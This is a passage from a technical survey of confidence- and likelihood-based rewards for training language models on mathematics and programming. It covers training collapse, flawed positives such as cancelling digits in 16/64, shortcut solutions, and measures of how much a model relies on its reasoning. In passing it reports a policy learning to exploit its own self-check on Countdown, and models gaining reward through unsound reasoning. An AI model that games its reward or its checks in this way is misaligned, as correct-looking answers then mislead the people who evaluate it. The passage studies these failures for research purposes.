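For most of the other rewards, He and colleagues give only a proof sketch, which assumes that a more probable response always receives a higher reward. This is true of the sequence probability but not always of an average, as the two-token guess and the 200-token solution show. The sketch leaves out self-certainty because a response can have high self-certainty without being probable.

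Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that rewards based on self-certainty, token-level entropy and trajectory log-probability all lower the policy's entropy. The proof for self-certainty and trajectory log-probability treats the policy as a table with a separate parameter for every choice, whereas a neural network shares its parameters among all questions.

### Early gains and later collapse

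In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 responses per problem. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later, the majority-voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the number of responses per question and the KL penalty, but these settings mainly affected when the decline began. With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

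They then compared majority voting with the four confidence rewards, tuning the settings for each separately. Sequence probability produced very short answers, while token-level entropy and trajectory log-probability produced repetitive text. Both outcomes follow from the reward formulas. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

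He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for all these rewards, but their evidence is weaker for self-certainty, which was stable in most of the settings they tried and brought little improvement. Other experiments, on different models, found a clear decline with self-certainty.

The theorem does not fully explain the collapse. If every question kept its first majority answer, accuracy on the training questions would approach the share of questions whose majority answer was right at the start, and would then stay there. In several of the majority-voting runs, almost every response received the wrong reward by the end, which can happen only if nearly all the majority answers are wrong. The majority answer must therefore have changed from right to wrong on many questions, which violates the theorem's first assumption. This probably happened because all questions share the policy's parameters,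 so strengthening an answer or a habit on one question affects the others.

Training can also improve the majority answer. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without using the answers. A single response was then right 68.1% of the time on average, while a majority vote over 1,024 responses from the untrained model was right on 50.8% of the problems. Under the theorem, the trained policy could not have exceeded the untrained model's majority vote. The test was small, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version showed a similar gain, from 37.3% to 48.9%.

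### Training on single problems and small sets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable token, had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

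The outcome mostly depended on whether the highest-reward response in each group was correct. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward response was usually right. Rewarding confidence can therefore correct a mistake when the policy's most confident full response is better than its greedy, token-by-token answer.

Training on wrong answers can still help on other problems. In another test, the researchers chose six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. Each time, its greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it may have been close to solving them anyway. The test shows that this effect is possible but gives little idea of how common it is.

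The size of the training set seems to matter more. He and colleagues trained with majority voting for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems but not on sets of 32 or 128. The result held in three repeated runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems. At the end, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original model, about half the value for 512 problems. They suggest that a small set lets the policy memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

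Another experiment used 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong at the start. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers were correct, yet accuracy on two competition sets still improved. The policy cannot have learned correct answers from these rewards, so the improvement must have come from something else.

### Which models gain

Instruction-tuned models, which have been trained to follow requests, seem to benefit less than base models. Zhang and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty as the reward and measured accuracy on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

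| Training steps | Base, MATH-500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruction-tuned, MATH-500 | Instruction-tuned, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.1% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% | 59.1% | 80.2% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 70.1% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% | 49.6% | 74.5% |

The base model's accuracy rises and then falls, while the instruction-tuned model's falls from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' entropy before training, which was 0.81 for the base model and 0.38 for the tuned one, so the tuned model had less useful uncertainty to remove. They tested this by averaging the two models' parameters in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the tuned model improved during training, while a mixture with 20% improved little or not at all.

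This was the only instruction-tuned model in their comparison. He and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B took longer to collapse than the base version, which failed by step 40. The two findings are compatible, because a model can decline slowly without ever improving.

Prior training on mathematics also helps. After 80 steps of self-certainty training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had risen from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH-500 and had not begun to decline. Larger models were not more stable in He and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

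### The same rewards on programming problems

A policy can often shorten its response to a mathematics problem and still reach the answer, but it has less room to do so in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write long chains of thought. They compared a reward from running test cases with four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token-level entropy, trajectory log-probability and the gap between the two most probable tokens.

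With the confidence rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With test cases, it remained at about 5,300. The confidence rewards also made words associated with reasoning rarer and increased repetition. Some other runs with confidence rewards failed by producing repetitive responses that nearly filled the 8,192-token limit.

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, also fell as training continued. With token-level entropy as the reward, accuracy reached 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that training with test cases reached at step 100, but it then declined. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

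Jin and colleagues also compared the policy's confidence on correct and incorrect programs. After training with self-certainty, confidence was higher on both, and it separated the two groups less well than after training with test cases. Training with self-certainty therefore weakened the relationship between confidence and correctness, which the reward depends on.

The damage partly persisted when the researchers continued training from self-certainty checkpoints with test cases as the reward. A checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as training with test cases from the beginning, so a short period of confidence training did no harm but brought no clear benefit. A checkpoint from step 105 reached only 12.0%.

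Self-certainty worked much better for Qwen3-4B. The model scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench when trained with self-certainty and 34.6% when trained with test cases, and the advantage lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two methods scored almost the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Confidence rewards can evidently work well for some models over a limited number of training steps.

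### Why a gain does not validate the reward

A rise in accuracy after confidence training does not necessarily mean that confidence identified the better reasoning. MATH-500 counts an answer only if the model puts it in the required format, so a model can also score higher by formatting more of its correct answers properly. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted the base model's correct answers that were in the wrong format.

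| Training steps | Correct answer, right format | Correct answer, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Zhang and colleagues give 235 as the final total of correct answers, but their breakdown by format adds up to 261 correct and 235 incorrect, so they seem to have swapped the two. Either way, the number of correct answers stayed almost the same over the first 20 steps, while the benchmark score rose by nearly 6 percentage points because the policy had learned to format its answers properly.

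Length limits can have a similar effect. On one polynomial division problem, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it reached the length limit and never gave a final answer. After 40 steps of training with token-level entropy, the model wrote a short, correct solution.

After 80 steps, the model wrote another fluent solution and reduced every power of x correctly, but then added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x and wrote −5x instead of −13x. Training had first removed unnecessary hesitation, but the model now gave an answer without checking it. One wrong sum in a fluent solution is a typical subtle reasoning error, and barely affects a reward that averages over hundreds of tokens. A verifier would catch this error only because it changed the final answer.

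A random reward is unrelated to the response, so any benefit from it must come from some other effect of the training procedure. Jin and colleagues included this control for two of their models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with random rewards, 14.5% with the best confidence reward, and 18.5% with rewards from test cases. On the 2024 AIME, the random reward did better than all four confidence rewards. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, random and confidence rewards gave comparable results.

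*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which spurious rewards lower a policy's entropy, because the limit on how far each token's probability can move in one step introduces a bias. A random reward could therefore produce some of the same sharpening as a confidence reward, rather than cancelling out and leaving the policy unchanged.

Jin and colleagues did not run the random control on Qwen3-4B, the model on which self-certainty did best. Self-certainty's lead of almost 7 points over test cases is hard to attribute to chance alone, but without the control it is unclear how much of the gain came from the confidence signal. Such a control also tests only whether the reward carries useful information about final answers.

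### Combining rewards

Combining rewards may delay or prevent collapse if their weaknesses have opposing effects. Joarder and colleagues combine self-certainty with a softer form of majority voting, which rewards each response by the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. Self-certainty alone led to repetitive templates of about 100 tokens with very low entropy, while the voting reward alone led to longer responses and rising entropy.

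Self-certainty has a larger scale than the voting reward. When the researchers added the two directly, self-certainty affected the update about ten times as strongly. They therefore normalise each reward separately within the group, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then add them with equal weight.

A further penalty limits how far the probabilities of 2% of the tokens in each batch can move. To choose these tokens, the software subtracts the batch average from each token's log-probability and from its advantage, then multiplies the two results. The product is high when a token is more probable than average and its response has an above-average advantage, or when both are below average. The penalty applies to the 2% with the highest products, which account for a disproportionate share of the loss of entropy.

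Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a single confidence or voting reward ended with 0.0% accuracy on GSM8K. The combined method kept about 88.9% of its best accuracy after 340 steps with the penalty, but broke down at around step 240 without it.

Joarder and colleagues make a good case that collapse is partly an engineering problem, contrary to He and colleagues' view. Still, 340 steps is fewer than the roughly 1,000 that He and colleagues reached with majority voting at its most stable settings, though the models, data and batch sizes differ. More importantly, both rewards come from the same policy. If the policy assigns high confidence to a wrong answer and gives it in most responses, both rewards will reinforce the error.

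A policy can also be prompted to judge its own solution, with that judgement used as the reward instead of its token probabilities. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, checked it when prompted, and received its own verdict as the reward. This worked much better than trajectory log-probability. The verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit the check, but their accuracy later recovered. Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to long arguments, where finding a subtle error can be as hard as avoiding it.

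### Training for calibration

Another approach is to make the confidence accurate before relying on it. In calibration training, the policy states a confidence q with each answer, and the software applies a penalty of (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If an answer is right 40% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.4 gives an average penalty of

0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.24

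A stated confidence of 1 gives an average penalty of 0.60. The average penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence q equals the actual rate of being right, so this training moves confidence towards accuracy, whereas sharpening simply raises it.

Calibration training needs c, and therefore correctness labels, which come from the reference answers or verifier that confidence rewards are meant to avoid. Replacing the labels with a majority vote would not work. Every response with the majority answer would get a c of 1, so the policy could reduce its penalty to zero by stating full confidence in that answer, even if it was wrong.

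The labels usually cover only the final answer. In the earlier example of x² = 5x, the response that divides by x would be labeled c = 1, and training would make the policy more confident in answers it reaches this way. Calibrating individual steps requires step-level labels, which are harder to obtain.

Calibration may also not last once confidence becomes the reward, because the policy can score higher by becoming more confident. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, confidence rose on both correct and incorrect programs. Keeping the policy calibrated would probably require new correctness labels throughout training, and the developers could use those labels directly as the reward.

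## Why flawed reasoning can receive a high likelihood

The argument that a likelihood reward can favour bad reasoning has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to some text, either the reference answer or the policy's own response.
2. These probabilities measure how predictable the text is, given what comes before it.
3. A false or unjustified step can leave that text just as predictable, or make it more so.
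4. Training makes a response more probable when its reward is above the average for its group.

If all four are true, training can make unsound reasoning more common.

The premises about what the reward depends on and what the probabilities measure follow from the definitions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the log-probability reward is consistent with the loss used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict ordinary text. The premise about training describes GRPO. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that, with 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including flawed positives. For the premise about false steps, one example is enough to show that it can happen, but finding out how often it happens requires measurement.

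### Cancelling the sixes

Suppose the question is to simplify 16/64, and the reference answer is 1/4. One chain of thought divides the numerator and the denominator by 16. Another cancels the 6 in both numbers and gets 1/4. This step is invalid because digits are not factors, so the result is right by luck. The same step turns 16/62 into 1/2, but the correct answer is 8/31. Excluding zeros and trivial cases such as 11/11, there are 720 fractions in which the last digit of a two-digit numerator is also the first digit of a two-digit denominator. Cancelling that digit gives the right answer for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

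Suppose the policy gives "1/4" a probability of 0.97 after the valid derivation and 0.98 after the invalid one. These numbers are made up, but their order is plausible. The invalid derivation cancels digits and ends with 1 and 4, which the policy only has to copy, whereas the valid one may leave it to work out 64 ÷ 16. A reference-likelihood reward is then higher for the invalid derivation.

GRPO enlarges this small preference. If a group contains two responses of each kind, the average reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the valid responses get an advantage of −1 and the invalid ones +1. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only −0.005 and +0.005. With a verifier's reward instead, all four sampled answers would be correct about 90% of the time, and their equal rewards would then produce no update.

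Subtracting a no-reasoning baseline does not help. If "1/4" has a probability of 0.60 directly after the question, the valid chain's reward becomes 0.37 and the invalid chain's becomes 0.38, so the invalid chain still ranks higher. If the baseline is 0.975, the valid chain's reward is negative and is set to 0, while the invalid chain's is 0.005. The difference from the baseline measures how much a chain raises the probability of the answer, and cancelling the sixes raises it even though the step is invalid.

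### When the answer does not depend on the bad step

A policy trained on many simplifications of 16/64 may assign "1/4" a probability of 0.96 before any reasoning. Almost any reasoning chain that does not support a different answer will then score well. This affects reference-likelihood rewards most, because they score only the answer. A confidence reward also counts the tokens of a flawed step, but the high probability of the answer still raises the score.

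In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested the extent to which models can reach correct answers without valid reasoning. They used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The generator records these dependencies, so a program can check every step of a solution. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations.

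One of these models was trained on solutions that belonged to other problems. It never wrote a valid solution, yet it answered 81.7% of new problems correctly at the difficulty it had trained on. A model trained to give only the answer, with no reasoning, reached 87.6%. Most of the correct answers therefore cannot have depended on the content of the written solution. Answering correctly without valid reasoning worked only for easy problems. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on mismatched solutions fell to 19.9%, close to the roughly 15% it would score by always answering 0, while a model trained on valid solutions reached 98.8%.

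The policy can also use an invalid step in its calculation and get the same answer that a valid step would give, as with the cancelled sixes. In one iGSM problem, the solution should add the number of salivary glands in each manatee, but the policy could mistakenly add the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Both numbers are 21, so the total would still be right.

### When the policy makes the same mistake

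A policy may have learned digit cancelling as a general rule. It then gives both the false step and its result a high probability. For 16/62, it might give "1/2" a probability of 0.95 and the reference answer, "8/31", only 0.01. A reference-likelihood reward would be low and would discourage the chain. A confidence reward would be about as high as for a correct solution, because the policy's own probabilities don't distinguish the false step from a correct one.

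If the policy shares a mistake, a reference answer exposes it only when the mistake leads to a different answer. The reference answer must also be correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

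Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, provide indirect evidence that models have trouble spotting their own mistakes. They collected proofs written by language models, had people grade them, and then asked models to judge the same proofs. Of the four models compared, all but Qwen3-235B-A22B were least accurate on their own proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and between 84.8% and 87.8% of the other models' proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so these were not simply hard to judge. The models wrote these verdicts when prompted, and a model's token probabilities might reveal more or less than its verdicts.

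Using a different model to compute the likelihood would remove some of these mistakes, but probably not all. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used nine leading models as judges. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about as much as two independent votes.

### When later text follows from the error

Each token's probability depends on everything before it, including any mistakes. Once the policy has written an error, the most probable continuation usually agrees with it, so only the tokens that introduce the error need to be improbable. In the cancelling chain, the word "cancel" might have a probability of 0.05, but "the sixes" and "which leaves 1 over 4" are obvious continuations after it.

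Staying consistent with an earlier mistake raises the average token likelihood used in most confidence rewards. These rewards may also discourage correction, since a sentence such as "wait, digits are not factors" breaks with the preceding text and is probably less predictable than continuing. Consistency can raise or lower a reference-likelihood reward. If the policy has decided to cancel the 6s, consistency leads it to "1/4" for 16/64, which is correct and raises the reward, and to "1/2" for 16/62, which is wrong and lowers it.

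Puduppully and colleagues found many solutions that were consistent in this way, even from a model trained only on valid solutions. They tested the model on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including problems longer than any it had trained on.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid solution | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
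| Of these, solutions with no fault in form or arithmetic | 19 | 200 | 384 |

None of the invalid solutions that reached these correct answers contained an arithmetic error. In nearly all cases in the last row, a step used the wrong quantity and then calculated correctly with it. A reader would have to compare the solution with the problem to find the fault. The researchers did not report what probability the model assigned to the faulty steps, so the experiment shows only that fluent, consistent errors are common on unfamiliar problems.

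### When an average hides one unlikely token

Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, except that a false step lowers one of them to 0.05. The logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051 and that of 0.05 is −2.996. The mean log-probability therefore changes by

(2.996 − 0.051) / 200 ≈ 0.015

The average log-probability per token falls from −0.051 to −0.066. Ten harmless but slightly unusual words, each with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.95, would lower it by the same amount.

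GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge even this small gap if the false step were the only difference between the responses. But responses also differ in wording and length. If these differences give the group a standard deviation of 0.05, the false step lowers the advantage by only about 0.3, which a plain style could easily offset.

Rewards based on entropy or self-certainty are even less sensitive, since they do not depend on which token the model sampled. Multiplying the probabilities avoids the averaging, and the unlikely token makes the product 19 times smaller. But about 57 extra tokens, each with probability 0.95, would have the same effect, so a smaller product can result from either a false step or a longer explanation.

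A reference-likelihood reward may average over the tokens of a long reference answer, though not over the chain of thought. The problem is somewhat different in this case because the reference text is correct. If a good chain of thought raises the probability of the one decisive token in a 200-token proof from 0.05 to 0.95, the average log-probability per token rises by only 0.015, so the reward barely increases.

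The two families of reward are therefore vulnerable in different ways:

| Why an unsound response scores well | Reference-likelihood reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| The answer does not depend on the bad step | Yes, since it scores only the answer | Partly, since the bad step's tokens also count |
| The policy makes the same mistake | Only if the mistake leads to the reference answer | Yes, whatever the answer |
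| Later text follows from the error | Only if the error leads to the reference answer | Yes |
| An average hides an unlikely token | Only in long reference answers | Yes, if it averages over tokens |

Whether the false step produces an unlikely token at all is a matter of measurement, and the answer varies with the kind of error.

### Leading to the answer, being used, and being sound

Researchers sometimes describe a reference-likelihood reward as a measure of how well the reasoning supports the answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026) describes a log-probability reward this way, with the qualification "under the current policy". The qualification matters because "support" can mean three things: that someone who follows the reasoning will arrive at the answer, that the policy used the reasoning to produce the answer, or that the reasoning is sound.

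These properties can occur separately. Cancelling the sixes is unsound, but it leads to 1/4 and a policy may well use it. The valid derivation also leads to 1/4, but a policy that could already produce the answer may not have used it. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions whose first 30% of sentences were scrambled into an unreadable block. The model never wrote a valid solution, but the unreadable text evidently helped it calculate, since it answered 74.9% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 24.7% for the model that gave only answers.

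Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose a measure for each of the first two properties. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures use. The software cuts the chain off after k tokens, makes the policy answer at once, and records the probability pₖ of its final answer. It then compares pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full chain of T tokens:

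CIR = average over k = 1, …, T of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose "1/4" has a probability of 0.02 for the first 80% of the cancelling chain and 0.98 after the sixes are cancelled. With natural logarithms, the divergence between 0.02 and 0.98 is about 0.60, so the CIR is 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. If the policy gives "1/4" a probability of 0.96 from the start, the CIR is close to zero.

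Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the chain leads another language model to the answer. The software removes the answer from the chain and gives the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues call this measure permissive because a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. A chain that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would probably pass too, even though that step is invalid.

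Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats validity as a separate property, and as the one that most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. It recommends explicit checks where possible, such as recalculating the arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than judging whether a chain of reasoning looks plausible.

### What training does to the use of reasoning

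Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, using a rule that scored the final answer. CIR declined on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the policy had practically settled on its answer before it wrote the chain. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with SR but only 0.17 with CIR, which could well be due to chance. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

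The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, accuracy was about 5 points higher on average than after training with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points better. So the low scores seem to reflect reasoning that the policy really did not need. Such cases are not universal, since neither measure declined on more than half of the tasks.

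One remedy is to reward these properties directly. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy might raise its SR by repeating the question in its chain, so they also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. This stricter SR also improved.

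Another remedy is to train the policy on good reasoning before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR were both close to zero, training on 64 chains written by a stronger model raised CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65.

All of this training used rewards that check answers, so any conclusion about likelihood rewards is an inference. The inference is strongest for the sequence probability, which equals the average exact-match reward when only one string counts as correct. There is little reason to expect such a reward to make the policy rely on its reasoning more than a verifier does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results on long proofs are consistent with this, since the chains of thought almost disappeared under a log-probability reward. The study with answer-checking rewards offers little guidance about confidence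 rewards.

Rewarding CIR and SR would still not settle the case of 16/64, because the cancelling chain can score well on both. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, add a judgement of quality. In their method, TraceLift, the policy writes only the reasoning, and a second model with fixed parameters, the executor, uses it to produce the answer:

reward = 0.5 × verifier result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

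The uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. A separate reward model supplies the quality score, between 0 and 1. Suppose the executor succeeds 90% of the time without reasoning, 97% with the valid derivation and 98% with the cancelled sixes. The uplifts are then 0.07 and 0.08. Multiplying them by quality scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.063 and 0.016, so the valid derivation scores higher.

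The multiplication has two drawbacks. If the executor always succeeds without help, no reasoning can produce a positive uplift. If two chains both lower the success rate by 10 points, the one with the higher quality score receives the larger penalty (−0.09 compared with −0.02).

Across three models, TraceLift improved average accuracy over training with the verifier alone by 2.0 to 2.6 points on programming and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics. Accuracy here counts correct final answers and working programs. The quality scores come from a model trained on another language model's ratings, so the method depends on how well that model recognises subtle errors.

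### How common flawed positives are

Ding and colleagues' model-generated labels marked 20% to 40% of correct responses as flawed, but they also found that these flawed positives had some benefit. They used how often the model answered a question correctly as a stand-in for the stage of learning, and flawed positives were most common on questions it rarely got right. When they penalised flawed positives as heavily as wrong answers from the start, accuracy on the 2024 AIME improved more slowly at first but ended up higher.

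Their method, FAPO, uses this pattern. A sound correct response gets a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0, and a wrong answer −1. Early in training, a group of eight responses might contain one flawed positive and seven wrong answers. The average reward is −0.875, so the flawed positive is above average and training reinforces it. Later, a group might contain five sound responses, one flawed positive and two wrong answers. The average is now 0.375, so training discourages the flawed positive.

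With FAPO, the share of flawed positives fell and accuracy improved on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on a set of difficult science questions. A 4-billion-parameter model that learned from Qwen3-32B's labels detects the flaws during FAPO training. Part of the drop in flawed positives could therefore come from chains that satisfy this family of models rather than from better reasoning.

Human grading gives a firmer figure, though for older models. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models from 2025, covering 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges were former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it. For 112 problems with a checkable final answer, the judges graded proofs only from responses that got the answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required. For o3, Dekoninck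 and colleagues report a loss of almost 30% and state that 59.5% of its answers contained a correct proof. Roughly 30% to 40% of o3's correct answers therefore had no valid proof, depending on how one reads these two figures.

The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so the difference between their figures is perhaps more informative than either figure alone. Even expert grading is imperfect. Two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded, and most of their disagreements arose because one had overlooked an error.

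In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined newer models' solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, looking for those that reach the correct answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of working through the derivation the problem calls for. Among 3,528 solutions from eleven models, the share of a model's correct answers that relied on such shortcuts ranged from 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 44.1% (GPT-4.1). Counting correct and incorrect solutions together, the rate was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

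A shortcut in this sense can be sound. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer. Their percentages therefore don't measure the rate of flawed positives. Guessing a formula in physics is closer to a flawed positive.

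The labels are also uncertain. Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one specialist for each, and a panel of three language models labelled the rest. On the 300 solutions, the panel agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time, found only 61% of the shortcuts the specialists had identified, and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their figures are lower bounds.

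That is true of the labelled set, where the specialists found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions. But if the same error rates applied to a model that used shortcuts in only 10% of its solutions, the panel would flag about 21%. The error rates must vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions. For models that rarely use shortcuts, the panel's figures could be too high or too low.

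None of these studies measured flawed positives in a policy trained with a likelihood reward, but they show that flawed positives would often be available to such a policy, especially on hard questions.

### When sound reasoning wins on average

The best reply to the argument is that training can favour sound reasoning simply because it usually makes the right answer more likely. Suppose 40% of the reasoning chains for a question are sound, and the reference answer has an average probability of 0.9 after those and 0.3 after the others. The group average is then 0.54. Sound chains are on average 0.36 above it and unsound ones 0.24 below it, so training favours the sound chains even though no step is checked.

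*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports this reply with a theorem and an experiment, both for rewards based on checking answers. The experiment compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning, and counts a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

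This can be true even though Ding and colleagues found that the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% during training. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60% while that share stays at 30%, the share of all responses that are both correct and soundly reasoned rises from 21% to 42%. Sound reasoning becomes more common overall, but a correct answer is no more likely to have sound reasoning behind it than before.

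The reply is weaker for confidence rewards because it would require the policy to be more confident in sound reasoning than in unsound reasoning. A policy that routinely cancels digits does not meet this requirement.

A reference-likelihood reward can favor sound reasoning on average and still reinforce an unsound response most strongly, if one kind of flaw scores much higher than the rest. Suppose a group has four sound chains with a reward of 0.9, three poor chains with 0.1, and one chain that cancels the sixes, with 0.98. The sound chains average 0.9 and the unsound ones 0.32. But the group average is 0.61, so the cancelling chain, at 0.37 above it, is reinforced more strongly than each sound chain, at 0.29 above it.

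Whether this becomes a habit depends on the other training questions. Digit cancelling would not persist if the model trained on a varied set of fractions, because it almost always gives the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with planted verifier faults in which the damage depended on how much reward a fault brought and how often the policy triggered it at the start. The policy did not learn to exploit a fault that gave reward only half the time. By analogy, the dangerous flaws are common ones that nearly always lead to the right answer on the training questions. Dividing by x without checking for zero is one, if the questions rarely ask about the solution x = 0. Extending a pattern from a few cases is another.

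Stronger models may have more flaws of this kind. Ren and colleagues' averages imply that GPT-4.1 was correct in about 7% of its solutions with shortcuts and 14% of those without. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were about 43% and 42%. This comparison is not a direct test, because the two groups contain different problems and some shortcuts are sound. But it suggests that proper derivations can lose their accuracy advantage when a model is good at guessing.

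An average is also a poor guide to questions harder than those in training. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, correct answers almost always came from valid solutions on problems with 15 operations, but not on problems with 23. When the task is to write a proof, the reasoning is what the model is asked to produce, so an invalid step is a failure even if it happens to lead to a true conclusion.

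## How well token probabilities locate wrong steps

A likelihood reward can penalise a wrong step only if the policy's probabilities differ between wrong and correct steps. Researchers can test this without any training by taking solutions in which someone has marked the first wrong step, scoring every step from a model's token probabilities, and checking whether the wrong step's score differs from the others.

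The first wrong step matters most because it is ambiguous whether later steps are wrong. If a solution gets 12 instead of 10 and then correctly doubles it to 24, the second step's result is wrong but its arithmetic is right.

*ProcessBench* (2025) is a widely used collection of such solutions in which people marked the errors. Its problems range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition mathematics (MATH) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2026), extends step-level checking to open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics, but none of the studies below tested token probabilities on it.

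### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the sixth is the first wrong one, and the score is the average entropy of each step's tokens. The numbers are made up:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (wrong) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

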